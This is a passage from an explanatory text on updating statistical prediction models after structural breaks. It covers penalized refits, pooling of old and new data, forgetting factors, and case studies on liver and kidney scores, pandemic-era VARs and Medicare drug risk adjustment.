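The penalty pulls each input's coefficient toward its most recent estimate, or toward zero if it has none. A larger λ keeps the new model closer to the old one, as in other penalized refits.

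The penalty can pull a new input's coefficient too far toward its target. Suppose the agency uses targets of 1.0 for tenure and 0 for skills, with λ = 25 and 100 new claims. Ignoring random variation, the estimated coefficient is 0.47 for tenure, close to the correct 0.4, but only 3.0 for skills instead of 6. The penalty affects skills more because the skills index varies by about half a point between claimants, whereas tenure varies by about five years. Measuring each input in standard deviations would remove this dependence on units. The analyst could also leave the new input out of the penalty. Van Wieringen and Binder used a single λ for all coefficients but suggest separate ones as an extension.

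Van Wieringen and Binder assume that the true coefficients never change. In one simulation, records arrived 25 at a time for a model with 101 coefficients. Estimates that used the previous ones as targets became steadily more accurate, while estimates that started afresh did not. To guard against an unrepresentative batch, van Wieringen and Binder also limit how much an update may worsen the fit to earlier data. This limit is sensible if an unusual batch is a fluke, but harmful after a structural break. With 10,000 old claims and 100 new ones, the squared error on the old claims may rise by only about 1%. In a model with tenure alone, the coefficient could then fall only from 1.0 to about 0.9, although the correct value under the new law is 0.52.

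Their applied example predicts suicide rates in English counties from 2008 to 2016, as the number of available health indicators rose from 1 to 23. Fitting a separate regression each year gave erratic coefficients. Penalizing changes in the coefficients from year to year made them much smoother, with a slightly worse fit. The smoothness is weak evidence of accuracy, because the penalty would produce it even if the true relations were changing.

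### Allowing the old and new populations to differ

Dempsey and Taylor (2025), in *Improving prediction in M-estimation by integrating external information from heterogeneous populations*, let the data determine how much to borrow. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a model with only the old inputs to the new records, and compare its coefficients with the published ones.
2. Fit the full model to the same records, and shift its coefficients to allow for the gap found in step 1. If the smaller model's coefficient is too high by chance, the full model's probably is too.
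3. Average the shifted and unshifted coefficients, giving more weight to the unshifted ones when the gap is too large to be chance.

In the agency's 100 new claims, a regression on tenure alone gives 0.52, with a standard error of 0.1, compared with the published 1.0. Step 2 attributes the whole gap to chance and moves the full model's coefficient for tenure from 0.4 to 0.88, the same wrong answer as before. In step 3, the weight on the unshifted coefficients is

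1 − τ / D

or zero if this is negative. D is the squared gap relative to its sampling variance, here (0.48 / 0.1)² ≈ 23. With a standard choice of how to measure error, τ is the number of old coefficients minus 2. If there are five and the other four match, the weight is 1 − 3/23 = 0.87, and the coefficient for tenure is 0.87 × 0.4 + 0.13 × 0.88 = 0.46. (The paper's main text attaches this weight to the shifted estimate, but its proof and case study use it as described here.)

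When there are at least three old coefficients, the method's average error across all coefficients is lower in large samples than with new data alone. Individual coefficients can still get worse, as the one for tenure does here. Dempsey and Taylor tested the method with 200 new records and 20,000 old ones while increasing the difference between the two populations. Its prediction error stayed below that of new data alone at every level of difference, whereas stopping at step 2 helped only when the difference was small. They also prove that the method does not improve the coefficients of new inputs in large samples.

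Their case study concerns phone messages that encourage medical interns to walk more. They treated 1,253 interns from 2023 as the old population and 859 from 2024 as the new one, with hours of sleep as the added input. The method used almost no information from the 2023 data, partly because the two years differed and partly because the 2024 data were already plentiful. It used more information from the old population when the researchers instead split the 2024 interns at random into a large "old" group and a small "new" one.

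In *A meta-inference framework to integrate multiple external models into a current study*, Gu, Taylor and Mukherjee (2020) similarly combined two published prostate cancer calculators with data on 678 men and two new markers. This reduced the variance of the predictions by 17.2% compared with using the 678 men alone. The estimator that produced this result, one of two they proposed, uses the coefficients from the new data for new inputs. An agency that wants a more precise coefficient for skills will usually have to test more claimants.

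### How the US liver score gained inputs

The MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) helps determine who gets a donated liver by predicting which patients are most likely to die soon without one. Its original inputs were three blood measurements: bilirubin, creatinine and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots). According to *New Developments and Challenges in Liver Transplantation*, the US began using the score to allocate livers in 2002, added sodium in 2016 and adopted a version called MELD 3.0 in 2023.

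The 2016 revision kept the old score and attached sodium to it:

new score = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − sodium) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − sodium)

Sodium values below 125 are treated as 125, and values above 137 are treated as 137. The last term makes low sodium matter less for patients who already have a high score. A sodium level of 125 adds about 8 points to a score of 20, but only 2 to a score of 35.

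Stanford Medicine's *new scoring system to fix sex disparity in liver transplants* (2022) reports that nearly a third of waiting patients had hepatitis C when researchers created the model, while later patients were older and more often had alcoholic or fatty liver disease. The score also put women at a disadvantage because it used creatinine, which muscle produces, to measure kidney function. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* explains that women have less muscle on average, so a woman got fewer points than a man with equally poor kidney function.

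Kim, Mannalithara and colleagues (2021) therefore re-estimated the whole formula in *MELD 3.0*, using patients who joined the waiting list from 2016 to 2018, and added sex and albumin, a blood protein, as inputs. The table compares the original score with MELD 3.0 for a patient whose sodium and albumin are normal, which makes the extra terms for those inputs zero.

| | Original MELD | MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
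| Doubling of creatinine | 6.6 points | 7.7 points |
| Doubling of bilirubin | 2.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Doubling of INR | 7.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Female sex | 0 points | 1.33 points |

The old coefficients changed by up to a fifth, so adding points for sex to the original formula would have given a different score from the new one. The changes come partly from the new inputs and partly from the new patients, and comparing the two formulas alone does not show how much each contributed.

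With MELD 3.0, an AUC-like measure of ranking rose only from 0.862 to 0.869, but the benefit was concentrated among women. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that the new score correctly reclassified 15% of women and 4% of men. A simulation cited in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* projected at least 20 fewer waiting-list deaths a year.

Results since the change in July 2023 are less encouraging. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* found that 180-day survival on the waiting list fell for both sexes and that women remained at a disadvantage. This doesn't prove that the 1.33 points are wrong. A new score changes who gets a transplant, and therefore which patients remain on the list. Women may also wait longer because many donated livers are too large for them, a problem that a better estimate of their risk cannot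 fix.

An added input may also fail to improve accuracy in other populations. *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* found that the version of MELD 3.0 without albumin was the most accurate score for men in a German cohort.

### What the remaining coefficients absorb

When an official decision removes an input, the omitted-variable formula applies in its original direction. If the agency may no longer use skills, refitting raises the coefficient for tenure from 0.4 to 0.4 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.52 under the new law, because tenure then partly stands in for skills.

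Whether this is acceptable depends on the purpose of the ban. If the aim is to stop collecting skills data, a refit is the obvious choice. If the aim is to keep outdated skills from affecting anyone's prediction, the agency can keep the coefficient of 0.4 and give everyone the average skills score. This would hardly affect accuracy under the new law, because tenure and skills are only weakly related, but under the old law it would have raised the typical error from 5 weeks to 5.8.

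### Removing race from the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, age and sex. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the original studies had a higher measured GFR at the same creatinine level, age and sex.

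In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that US laboratories switch to an equation that does not use race. Lesley Inker and colleagues had produced it by refitting the formula without race. They tested several equations on 4,050 people from other studies, 14% of whom were Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

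| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, without race but with cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier affected only Black patients. Refitting the equation roughly halved the error for Black patients but raised it for everyone else, because the remaining terms absorbed part of the multiplier. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL, the 2009 equation gives 58 if he is Black and 50 if he is not. The 2021 equation gives 53 in both cases.

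The size of this compromise depends on the share of Black patients in the training data, which was 31.5%. If race had been unrelated to the other inputs, a refit would have raised the baseline by a factor of 1.159^0.315, or about 5%. Under the same assumption, a refit on a population that is 14% Black would have raised it by 2%. The refitted equation therefore tends to give estimates that are too high where Black patients are a smaller share than in the training data. This supports the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine's advice to European laboratories not to adopt the equation.

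One argument for dropping race is that the multiplier had no established biological explanation. Researchers had suggested that differences in muscle mass explained it, but the evidence was weak. If race stood in for unrecorded factors, its coefficient could change between populations where those factors were linked to race differently. Justine Bukabau and colleagues found in 2019 that the 2009 equation worked better without the multiplier in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ivory Coast. The equation also required a yes-or-no answer from people of mixed ancestry, for whom neither value was clearly right.

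The multiplier also affected access to treatment. US patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant when their GFR falls to 20, and a higher estimate delays that start. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022 and then required hospitals to correct past waiting times. By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing.

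The main argument against removing race from the equation is accuracy, because the difference in median error between Black and other participants rose from 3.2 to 7.5. An estimate that is too low can lead doctors to withhold a drug or reject a willing kidney donor, and one that is too high can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. The 2009 equation also made errors, so the choice of equation partly depends on which patients the errors affect and at which thresholds.

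Adding cystatin C, another substance in the blood that the kidneys filter, eases much of this conflict. Its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does, and when the model uses both measurements but not race, the difference between the groups falls to 3.0. The cystatin C test costs more, and inflammation, obesity and steroid treatment can distort its result. For decisions near a threshold, such as a patient's place on a transplant list, the extra measurement is probably worth the cost.

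## Should data from before the change be kept or discarded?

When a law changes the relation between tenure and time on benefit, the agency has many claims from before the change and far fewer from after it. Using only the new claims gives a noisy estimate of the new relation, but adding the old ones biases it. Which problem is worse depends on how far the coefficient has moved.

### The pooling rule

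Suppose the agency has n₁ old claims and n₂ new ones, and an estimate of the tenure coefficient from n claims has variance σ²/n. Let Δ be the true shift in the coefficient. With the new claims alone, the average squared error is σ²/n₂. Pooling all the claims gives the old ones a share n₁/(n₁ + n₂) of the weight, so

average squared error = [n₁/(n₁ + n₂)]² × Δ² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂)

The first term is the bias and the second is the noise. Comparing this with σ²/n₂ and simplifying shows that pooling is better when

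|Δ| < σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In the agency's case σ is 1, because the typical error is five weeks and tenure has a standard deviation of five years. With 10,000 old claims and 100 new ones, the threshold is about 0.10 weeks per year of tenure. Having a million old claims would hardly change the threshold. The retraining law lowered the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3, and this shift of 0.2 is above the threshold, so pooling would make the estimate worse.

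The agency doesn't have to choose between these extremes. If it gives the old estimate a weight w and the new one 1 − w, the error is smallest when

w = (σ²/n₂) / (Δ² + σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂)

The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for each approach.

| True shift | Best weight on the old estimate | Error, new claims only | Error, all claims pooled | Error, best weight |
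|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.198 | 0.089 |

The formula also means that the old claims are as informative as σ²/(Δ² + σ²/n₁) new ones. The 10,000 old claims are equivalent to about 385 new claims if the shift is 0.05, but only 25 if it is 0.2.

### Why the choice is hard in practice

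The agency doesn't know Δ, but it can estimate it from the difference between the old and new estimates, which has a standard error of 0.10. If the true shift is 0.05, the observed difference will be between −0.15 and 0.25 in 95% of samples. Putting 0 into the formula gives the old estimate a weight of 0.99, and putting in 0.25 gives it 0.14. Noise also makes the shift look larger on average. Even if nothing has changed, the typical observed difference is 0.10, which would lower the weight from 0.99 to 0.50.

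As with refitting, waiting for a statistically significant difference before discarding the old data can be a mistake. If the true shift is 0.2, the test would miss it about half the time, and pooling the old and new data would then double the typical error.

### Windows

The simplest method is to train on a fixed window, such as the latest 1,000 claims. In a stable period, this wastes data. The standard error of the tenure coefficient is 0.032 with 1,000 claims, compared with 0.010 with 10,000. When 100 claims have arrived after a sudden change, 90% of the window still comes from before it.

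Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out how many observations from before a break a window should include. For a single coefficient and data that are equally noisy before and after the break, the best share of old records in the window is σ²/(2n₂Δ²), where σ² is the noise variance, n₂ is the number of new records and Δ is the shift in the coefficient. If this exceeds the old records' share of the whole dataset, the window should include all of them. With 100 new claims, a shift of 0.2 and a noise variance of 1, the best share is 12.5%, or about 14 old claims. This lowers the typical error only from 0.100 to 0.097, while the best weight on all 10,000 old claims lowers it to 0.089. Weighting can use every old claim a little, whereas a window has to count each claim fully or leave it out. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all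 observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, proposed a method that gives each regime a different weight, and it reduced the forecast error in their simulations.

The value of old data depends on noise as well as the size of the shift. Pesaran and Timmermann show that old data are more useful if they are less noisy than the new data. If a change makes outcomes less predictable but doesn't change the coefficients, it can be best to estimate them from the whole history.

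These results assume that the analyst knows the date and size of the break. To see what happens otherwise, Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 series for each of several kinds of break and compared four main strategies:

- Estimate the date of the break and use only later data.
- Estimate the date and size of the break, then calculate the best window.
- Try many starting dates and keep the one that would have forecast the last quarter of the data most accurately.
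- Average the forecasts from many starting dates.

The table gives the average squared forecast error relative to using all the data, for a break halfway through 100 observations. Values below 1 are improvements.

| What changes | Later data only | Calculated window | Most accurate window | Average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| A coefficient rises from 1 to 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
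| A coefficient rises from 1 to 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Noise quadruples, coefficients stay the same | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The calculated window was usually slightly worse than using only data from after the break, even when the researchers supplied the break's true date. Some older data can help, as the theory predicts, but errors in estimating the break cancelled out the benefit. When the break was small, and therefore hard to date, it was better not to estimate the date.

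Choosing the window by past accuracy works badly soon after a break. When the larger change came after 75 of the 100 observations, this method's squared error was 40% higher than the error from using only data after the estimated break date. The method kept the last 25 observations for testing and needed at least 10 for fitting, so every window it could choose began before the break. An agency that knows the date of a new law should use that date, since it then avoids one of the two estimation problems, estimating when the break occurred.

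(These simulations forecast a single series from its own past and one other variable. An agency with hundreds of claims a month would find a break of the same size easier to date.)

In a more recent comparison on real data, *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) predicted failures of hard drives and computing jobs, retraining their models either on a sliding window or on the full history. Both methods had the same AUC for hard drives. The window did about 1% better on jobs at Alibaba, and the full history did up to 1.5% better on jobs at Google. Retraining on the window used up to 25% less energy.

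The small differences are unsurprising because the researchers trained each initial model on half of the dataset and kept the window at about that size. Even at the last retraining, the full history was less than twice as long as the window. The longest dataset covered one year. The models were also random forests rather than regressions, and refitting a small regression takes negligible energy. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a benefit agency should keep claims from five years ago.

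### Exponential forgetting

A window drops a claim suddenly when it reaches a certain age. Exponential forgetting reduces its influence gradually, by multiplying the weight of every earlier claim by a factor λ, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. If x is tenure and y is weeks on benefit, both measured from their averages, the analyst only has to update two totals:

A_t = λA_(t−1) + x_t²

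B_t = λB_(t−1) + x_t y_t

The coefficient is B_t / A_t. With λ = 1, this is ordinary least squares on the whole history.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted claims that would give an equally precise estimate. It is the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights, which after many claims comes to

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.99, this is 199 claims. (The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ) = 100, another common measure of the method's memory.) A window of 199 claims gives the same precision, and its claims have the same average age. The two methods respond differently to a sudden change. After 100 new claims, those from before the change still have 37% of the weight under forgetting and 50% in the window. After 199, they have 14% under forgetting and none in the window.

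The best λ depends on how fast the relation is changing. Giving old claims more weight makes the estimate more outdated, while giving them less makes it noisier. Suppose the right coefficient for tenure falls steadily by 0.1 a year and the agency receives 1,200 finished claims a year. The combined error is then smallest at an effective sample size of about 660, or λ = 0.997. If the coefficient fell twice as fast, the best size would be about 415.

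Anagnostopoulos, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Handling the risk of obsolete information*, tried different forgetting factors in tree-based regression on data with slow and fast drift. The error was typically lowest with an intermediate amount of forgetting.

They also warn against discarding old data just because a model's performance has fallen. Their example uses 4,635 credit card accounts, of which 755 defaulted within a year. A model that predicted default only from home ownership got worse at separating good accounts from bad ones, but retraining it on data from January 2009 did not help. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues say this is because the default rates of homeowners and non-homeowners had not clearly changed. The example is less informative than it seems, because a model with a single yes-or-no input can only rank one group above the other. Retraining could have improved the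 ranking only if the riskier group had become the safer one.

One suggestion is to check whether the coefficients are changing. The coefficient for home ownership seemed to move between monthly windows, but with only about 30 defaults a month, much of that movement was probably noise.

### Discounting the old data with a prior

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that represents what is plausible before seeing the new data. A power prior uses the old records for this purpose but discounts them:

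updated distribution ∝ likelihood of new data × (likelihood of old data)^a × initial prior

Each old claim gets *a* times the weight of a new one. Setting *a* to 0 ignores the old data, setting it to 1 pools everything, and values in between keep the old data at a reduced weight. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues point out that *a* works the same way as a forgetting factor.

Discounting the old data by half may not be enough. With a = 0.5, the agency's 10,000 old claims count as 5,000 new ones and still have 98% of the weight. The best weight requires a to be about 0.04 for a shift of 0.05, and only 0.0025 for a shift of 0.2.

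The agency may find it easier to use a normal prior for the new coefficient, centred on the old one, with a variance based on how far similar laws have moved the coefficient before. That variance replaces Δ² in the formula for the best weight. If past reforms typically moved the coefficient by 0.1 in either direction, the old estimate gets a weight of 0.50. This avoids estimating Δ from 100 noisy claims, but it assumes that the new law is similar to earlier ones.

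### Estimating only the difference

When a model has many inputs, a law may change only a few of its coefficients. Windows and forgetting factors discard information about all of them equally. A transfer estimator instead keeps the old model and, like SGShift, estimates a correction to it:

1. For each new claim, subtract the old model's prediction from the actual weeks on benefit.
2. Regress the remainder on the inputs, with a penalty for large coefficients.
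3. Add the resulting coefficients to the old ones.

Van Wieringen and Binder show that this gives exactly the same result as their penalty on the distance between new and old coefficients. It is also equivalent to a normal prior centred on the old coefficients.

After the retraining law, the remainder falls by 0.2 weeks for each year of tenure. If the penalty gives the old coefficient a weight of 0.20, the estimated difference shrinks from −0.2 to −0.16, and the new coefficient is 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34. The differences for age and industry should be close to zero, so the 10,000 old claims still help estimate their coefficients. SGShift's penalty, which leaves most coefficients unchanged, suits a law that affects only one or two inputs.

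The method works less well when the law changes many coefficients by large amounts.

### What to do with the pandemic months

The COVID-19 pandemic raised a different problem, because a few months of data were so extreme that they could distort a model fitted to decades of observations. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points between March and April 2020, roughly 100 times a typical monthly change. Economists disagreed about how to treat these months in vector autoregressions (VARs), sets of regressions that predict several economic series from their past values.

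Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping everything after that. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, keep the extreme months but allow their errors to be larger:

outcomes in month t = prediction from past months + s_t × ordinary error

The factor s_t is 1 before March 2020, takes a separate value in each of March, April and May, and then declines gradually towards 1. Dividing the equation by s_t gives an ordinary regression in which each month has a weight of 1/s_t², so dropping a month is the same as making its s_t infinite. The estimates of s_t for March, April and May were about 17, 70 and 20, so April 2020 had about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month.

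The two approaches therefore give nearly the same coefficients, and Lenza and Primiceri accept dropping the pandemic months when the goal is to estimate them. Treating those months as normal data gave nonsensical results. The dispute is mainly about forecast uncertainty. A model estimated without those months implies that future errors will be as small as they were before the pandemic. In Lenza and Primiceri's model, the multiplier on the size of errors was expected to move about 20% closer to 1 each month, so errors in December 2020 would still be about five times their normal size. They had to assume that rate because their data ended in May.

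Schorfheide and Song published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021, using coefficients estimated on data up to January 2020. The early forecasts were poor. In May 2020, the model predicted that unemployment would stay above 13% until the end of 2021, but it soon fell below 6%. From July 2020, the forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. Schorfheide and Song also tried Lenza and Primiceri's method on 2021 forecasts. It gave similar central forecasts but much wider ranges, and Schorfheide and Song judged the range for GDP unreasonable.

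This is limited evidence for dropping the months. There were only 17 forecast dates, and the comparison relies on graphs instead of summary statistics. Some of Schorfheide and Song's forecast ranges were also too narrow. Unemployment fell faster than the 90% range from July 2020 allowed, and consumption in the second quarter of 2021 was outside the range forecast in December. Lenza and Primiceri first wrote that dropping the months "vastly underestimates" uncertainty, but they softened this to "may underestimate" in the published version of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022).

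*A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (2026) tested 19 models on US quarterly data, with forecasts starting from the end of 2020. The table compares models from the same software package that differ in how they treat the size of errors. The score measures how much probability a model assigned to the actual outcome, and higher (less negative) is better.

| Package | Size of errors | Score, one quarter ahead | Score, one year ahead |
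|---|---|---|---|
| First | Constant | −15.94 | −17.80 |
| First | Lenza and Primiceri's pandemic scaling | −16.19 | −18.76 |
| Second | Constant | −15.08 | −18.23 |
| Second | Changes continuously | −13.08 | −16.99 |

The pandemic scaling did slightly worse than no adjustment, but allowing the size of errors to change throughout the sample helped considerably. The test did not include a model that dropped the extreme months, so it doesn't settle whether to keep or discard them.

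Other work also favours a compromise. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, warn that ignoring uncertainty about when outliers occur makes forecast ranges strikingly narrow. In the published version (2024), they found that a model with both temporary and lasting changes in the size of errors fitted the pandemic period best. *Pandemic Priors* treats dropping the pandemic months as an extreme case of a more general method, and finds that the best setting ignores most, but not all, of the information in those months.

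Whether an agency drops or downweights such months hardly matters if it only ranks claimants, because both methods give nearly the same coefficients. The choice matters more if the agency also forecasts its spending and needs to know how far off the total could be. Lenza and Primiceri's scaling can't be applied directly to a logistic regression, because the predicted probability already determines the variance of the outcome.

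The scaling also assumes that the pandemic made outcomes noisier without changing the coefficients. This was not true of US credit records, where relief laws hid missed payments. Those records belong to a separate regime, so it would be a mistake to treat them as noisy examples of the normal one.

### When an old regime returns

All these methods assume that recent data are the most relevant. That assumption fails when a legislature repeals a law or an emergency programme ends. Suppose the retraining law lasts three years, during which 3,600 claims finish. A forgetting factor of 0.997 then gives all claims from before the law a combined weight of about 0.002%, and a 1,000-claim window contains none of them. The agency would have to relearn the old relation from scratch.

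If it has kept the old data, it can start using the earlier coefficient of 0.5 again on the day of the repeal. If the right coefficient returns to within 0.05 of its old value, the 10,000 archived claims are at least as useful as 385 new ones. Collecting that many at 100 a month would take almost four months, plus the outcome delay.

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues leave recurring patterns out of their analysis because these "trivialise the discussion". That is fair if the old relation returns exactly and on a known date, but repealing a policy may not restore it. Workers who have retrained keep their new skills, so the link between tenure and outdated skills may take years to recover. It is therefore best to test an archived model before reusing it.

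Choosing between two stored models takes much less data than estimating a new one. Suppose the two formulas are 12 + 0.5 × years and 12 + 0.3 × years, and one of them is right. If the agency picks the formula with the smaller squared error, it needs about 33 finished claims to be right 90% of the time. A coefficient estimated from those 33 claims alone would have a standard error of 0.17, almost as large as the 0.2 difference between the two formulas' coefficients.

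If neither formula is quite right, van Wieringen and Binder's penalty can use several old estimates at once. The analyst chooses each one's weight by testing on held-out data, and the penalty pulls the new coefficient towards the estimates' weighted average. With equal weights on 0.5 and 0.3, the target would be 0.4.

The agency has these options only if it archives each model with its dates, definitions and the laws in force, and labels unusual records instead of deleting them. For example, the software from *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) lets users keep the original 2020 and 2021 figures for the real economy, or treat them as missing and estimate them from prices and financial data. Researchers can therefore change how they handle the pandemic years without collecting the data again.

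Keeping individual records may conflict with privacy rules. For a linear regression, the agency can delete them and still reproduce the model exactly from totals. With three inputs, it needs 15 numbers for each regime: the number of claims, the sums of the inputs and the outcome, and the sums of their squares and pairwise products. It can give these totals any weight when adding them to those from a later regime. But it cannot work out from the totals how an omitted input, such as skills, was related to tenure, so if it expects to extend its model, it has a reason to keep at least a sample of the full records.

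## What can be done before data from the new regime exist?

Archived data help when an old regime returns, but a new law may create a relationship that no past record contains. Suppose a law cuts the maximum length of benefit from 26 weeks to 20 for claims made on or after 1 July. No claimant can exhaust the benefit under the new rule until the middle of November, and by then the agency will have made predictions for 20 weeks of new claims. But the agency knows the law's text and start date in advance, and it still has its old records.

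### Recomputing past records

One option is to apply the new rule to old claims and refit the model to the recomputed outcomes. Under a 20-week limit, for example, a past claim of 12 weeks stays at 12, while one of 23 weeks becomes a claim of 20 weeks that ended when benefits ran out.

This works only if the old records contain enough detail. If the law extended the benefit to 39 weeks instead, the analyst would need to know when people who exhausted it at 26 weeks would have stopped claiming. Some might have found work in week 27 and others not for a year, but their old claims look the same.

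Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, recomputes records on a large scale. Private plans provide its drug coverage, and the government pays them more for people with higher expected costs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, uses a linear regression to predict what a plan will spend on a person's drugs in a year, from inputs including age, sex and the previous year's diagnoses. CMS divides each coefficient by the average predicted cost, so the average person has a score of 1.

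The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 changed who pays for the drugs. From 2025, it limited a patient's own spending to $2,000 a year and made plans responsible for much more of the cost of expensive prescriptions. The 2027 model, which CMS completed in April 2026, uses diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024, before most of these changes. CMS's *Advance Notice of Methodological Changes for Calendar Year (CY) 2027* (2026) and CMS's *2026 advance notice* explain how it repriced the old prescriptions:

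1. For ten drugs with negotiated prices from 2026, replace the recorded price with the negotiated one, adjusted for inflation back to the year of the prescription.
2. Adjust the $2,000 limit for the growth in drug spending, which makes it $1,850 in 2024.
3. Divide the cost of each prescription between the patient, the plan, the manufacturer and the government under the 2027 rules.
4. Add up the plan's share for each person and regress it on the inputs.

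For example, take a patient without a low-income subsidy who needs $20,000 of a drug from a small manufacturer that qualifies for a reduced discount. Under the 2027 rules, the patient pays the first $700 and then 25% until their own payments reach $2,400, which happens at a total cost of $7,500. The plan pays 70% of the $6,800 in between and 75% of the remaining $12,500, a total of $14,135. With the 2026 shares of 73% and 78%, it would have paid $14,714. (These are the limits for 2027 itself. Repricing a 2024 prescription requires lower ones.)

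The effect on predictions can be large and uneven. CMS's *2025 Part D Risk Adjustment Model Update User Group* (2023) applied the old rules and the 2025 rules to the same 2018 diagnoses and 2019 costs, so only the benefit rules differed. Each relative cost in the table is a group's average cost divided by the overall average.

| Group | Predicted plan cost, old rules | Predicted plan cost, new rules | Relative cost, old rules | Relative cost, new rules |
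|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $1,137 | $2,264 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Low income, under 65 | $2,068 | $5,382 | 1.82 | 2.38 |
| Low income, 65 and over | $1,550 | $3,390 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| Other incomes, under 65 | $1,285 | $2,554 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Other incomes, 65 and over | $880 | $1,465 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

(The four groups exclude new enrollees and people in long-term institutions.)

Doubling every prediction would have corrected the overall average but left predictions about 23% too low for low-income people under 65 and 20% too high for people aged 65 and over with other incomes. A government subsidy had paid low-income patients' costs in one phase of the benefit, and the law moved most of those costs to the plans by removing that phase.

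### Which coefficients moved in 2027?

The changes between the 2026 and 2027 models are harder to interpret. *Summary* (2026), by the actuarial firm Wakely, compares total coefficients for groups of diseases. Among people aged 65 and over without a low income, the total for cancer rose from 27.189 to 31.679. Coefficients for glaucoma fell in nearly every group of patients.

A total can mislead when one disease dominates it. For people under 65 without a low income, the total of the cardiovascular coefficients rose from 8.046 to 10.424. In the final coefficients, published in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), 8.900 of the 10.424 is for pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare disease with very expensive drugs. The coefficient for heart failure is only 0.183.

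The law is only one of several reasons for the changes. CMS also moved to newer data, excluded some kinds of diagnosis record, and set separate coefficients for drug-only plans and for combined plans, which also provide medical care. A single set would have overestimated costs by 6.6% in combined plans and underestimated them by 10.2% in drug-only plans. For people aged 65 and over without a low income, the new coefficient for diabetes with complications is 0.429 in combined plans and 0.616 in drug-only plans, or about $1,090 and $1,570 a year. Wakely's totals compare the shared 2026 coefficients with those for combined plans alone, so part of each change may come from separating the two kinds of plan.

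To isolate the effect of the law, an analyst would have to change the rules and nothing else, as in the 2023 comparison.

### What repricing misses

CMS assumed no change in behaviour. Several organisations objected that data from before the redesign could not reflect later drug use, and a few pointed out that lower charges encourage people to use more of a drug. CMS replied that modelling future behaviour would introduce error, and that it would account for changes in use once they appeared in the data.

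But repricing past prescriptions leaves out those that patients will fill only under the new rules. Suppose 100 people have a disease whose drug costs the plan $14,135 a year per patient treated, and 60 of them took the drug under the old rules. Repricing gives an average cost of $8,481 per person with the disease. If the lower limit on patients' spending leads another 15 to take the drug, the true average is $10,601, or 25% more.

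If use rose by 25% for every disease, the scores would still be right, because CMS divides each coefficient by the average. The error comes from responses that differ by disease, which seem likely because the limit matters most to people with expensive drugs. CMS is right that a poor forecast of behaviour could make the model worse. But assuming no response is also a forecast, and a small adjustment based on earlier changes in patient charges might be better than none.

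Some of the remaining error has a predictable direction. Negotiated prices for a second group of drugs take effect in 2027, but they became public in November 2025, too late for CMS to include them in the 2027 model. In its 2026 notice, CMS argued that a model that ignored negotiated prices would probably overestimate the cost of diseases treated with those drugs and underestimate the cost of others. By the same reasoning, the 2027 model probably makes both errors.

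These problems cannot show up in the published accuracy figures. CMS reports that predicted costs equal actual costs on average in both kinds of plan, but the "actual" costs are the same repriced 2024 costs it used to fit the model. A regression can match the average of its training data even if patients behave differently in 2027.

CMS projects one trend forward, the rise in average scores as plans record more diagnoses. It fits a line to the average scores from 2020 to 2024, with an extra coefficient for the years from 2021 onwards to allow for the pandemic. Because 2020 is the only year before the change, the extra coefficient lets the model fit that year exactly, so the slope depends only on the other four years. For combined plans, extending the line to 2027 gives an average score of 1.109, so CMS divides those plans' scores by 1.109.

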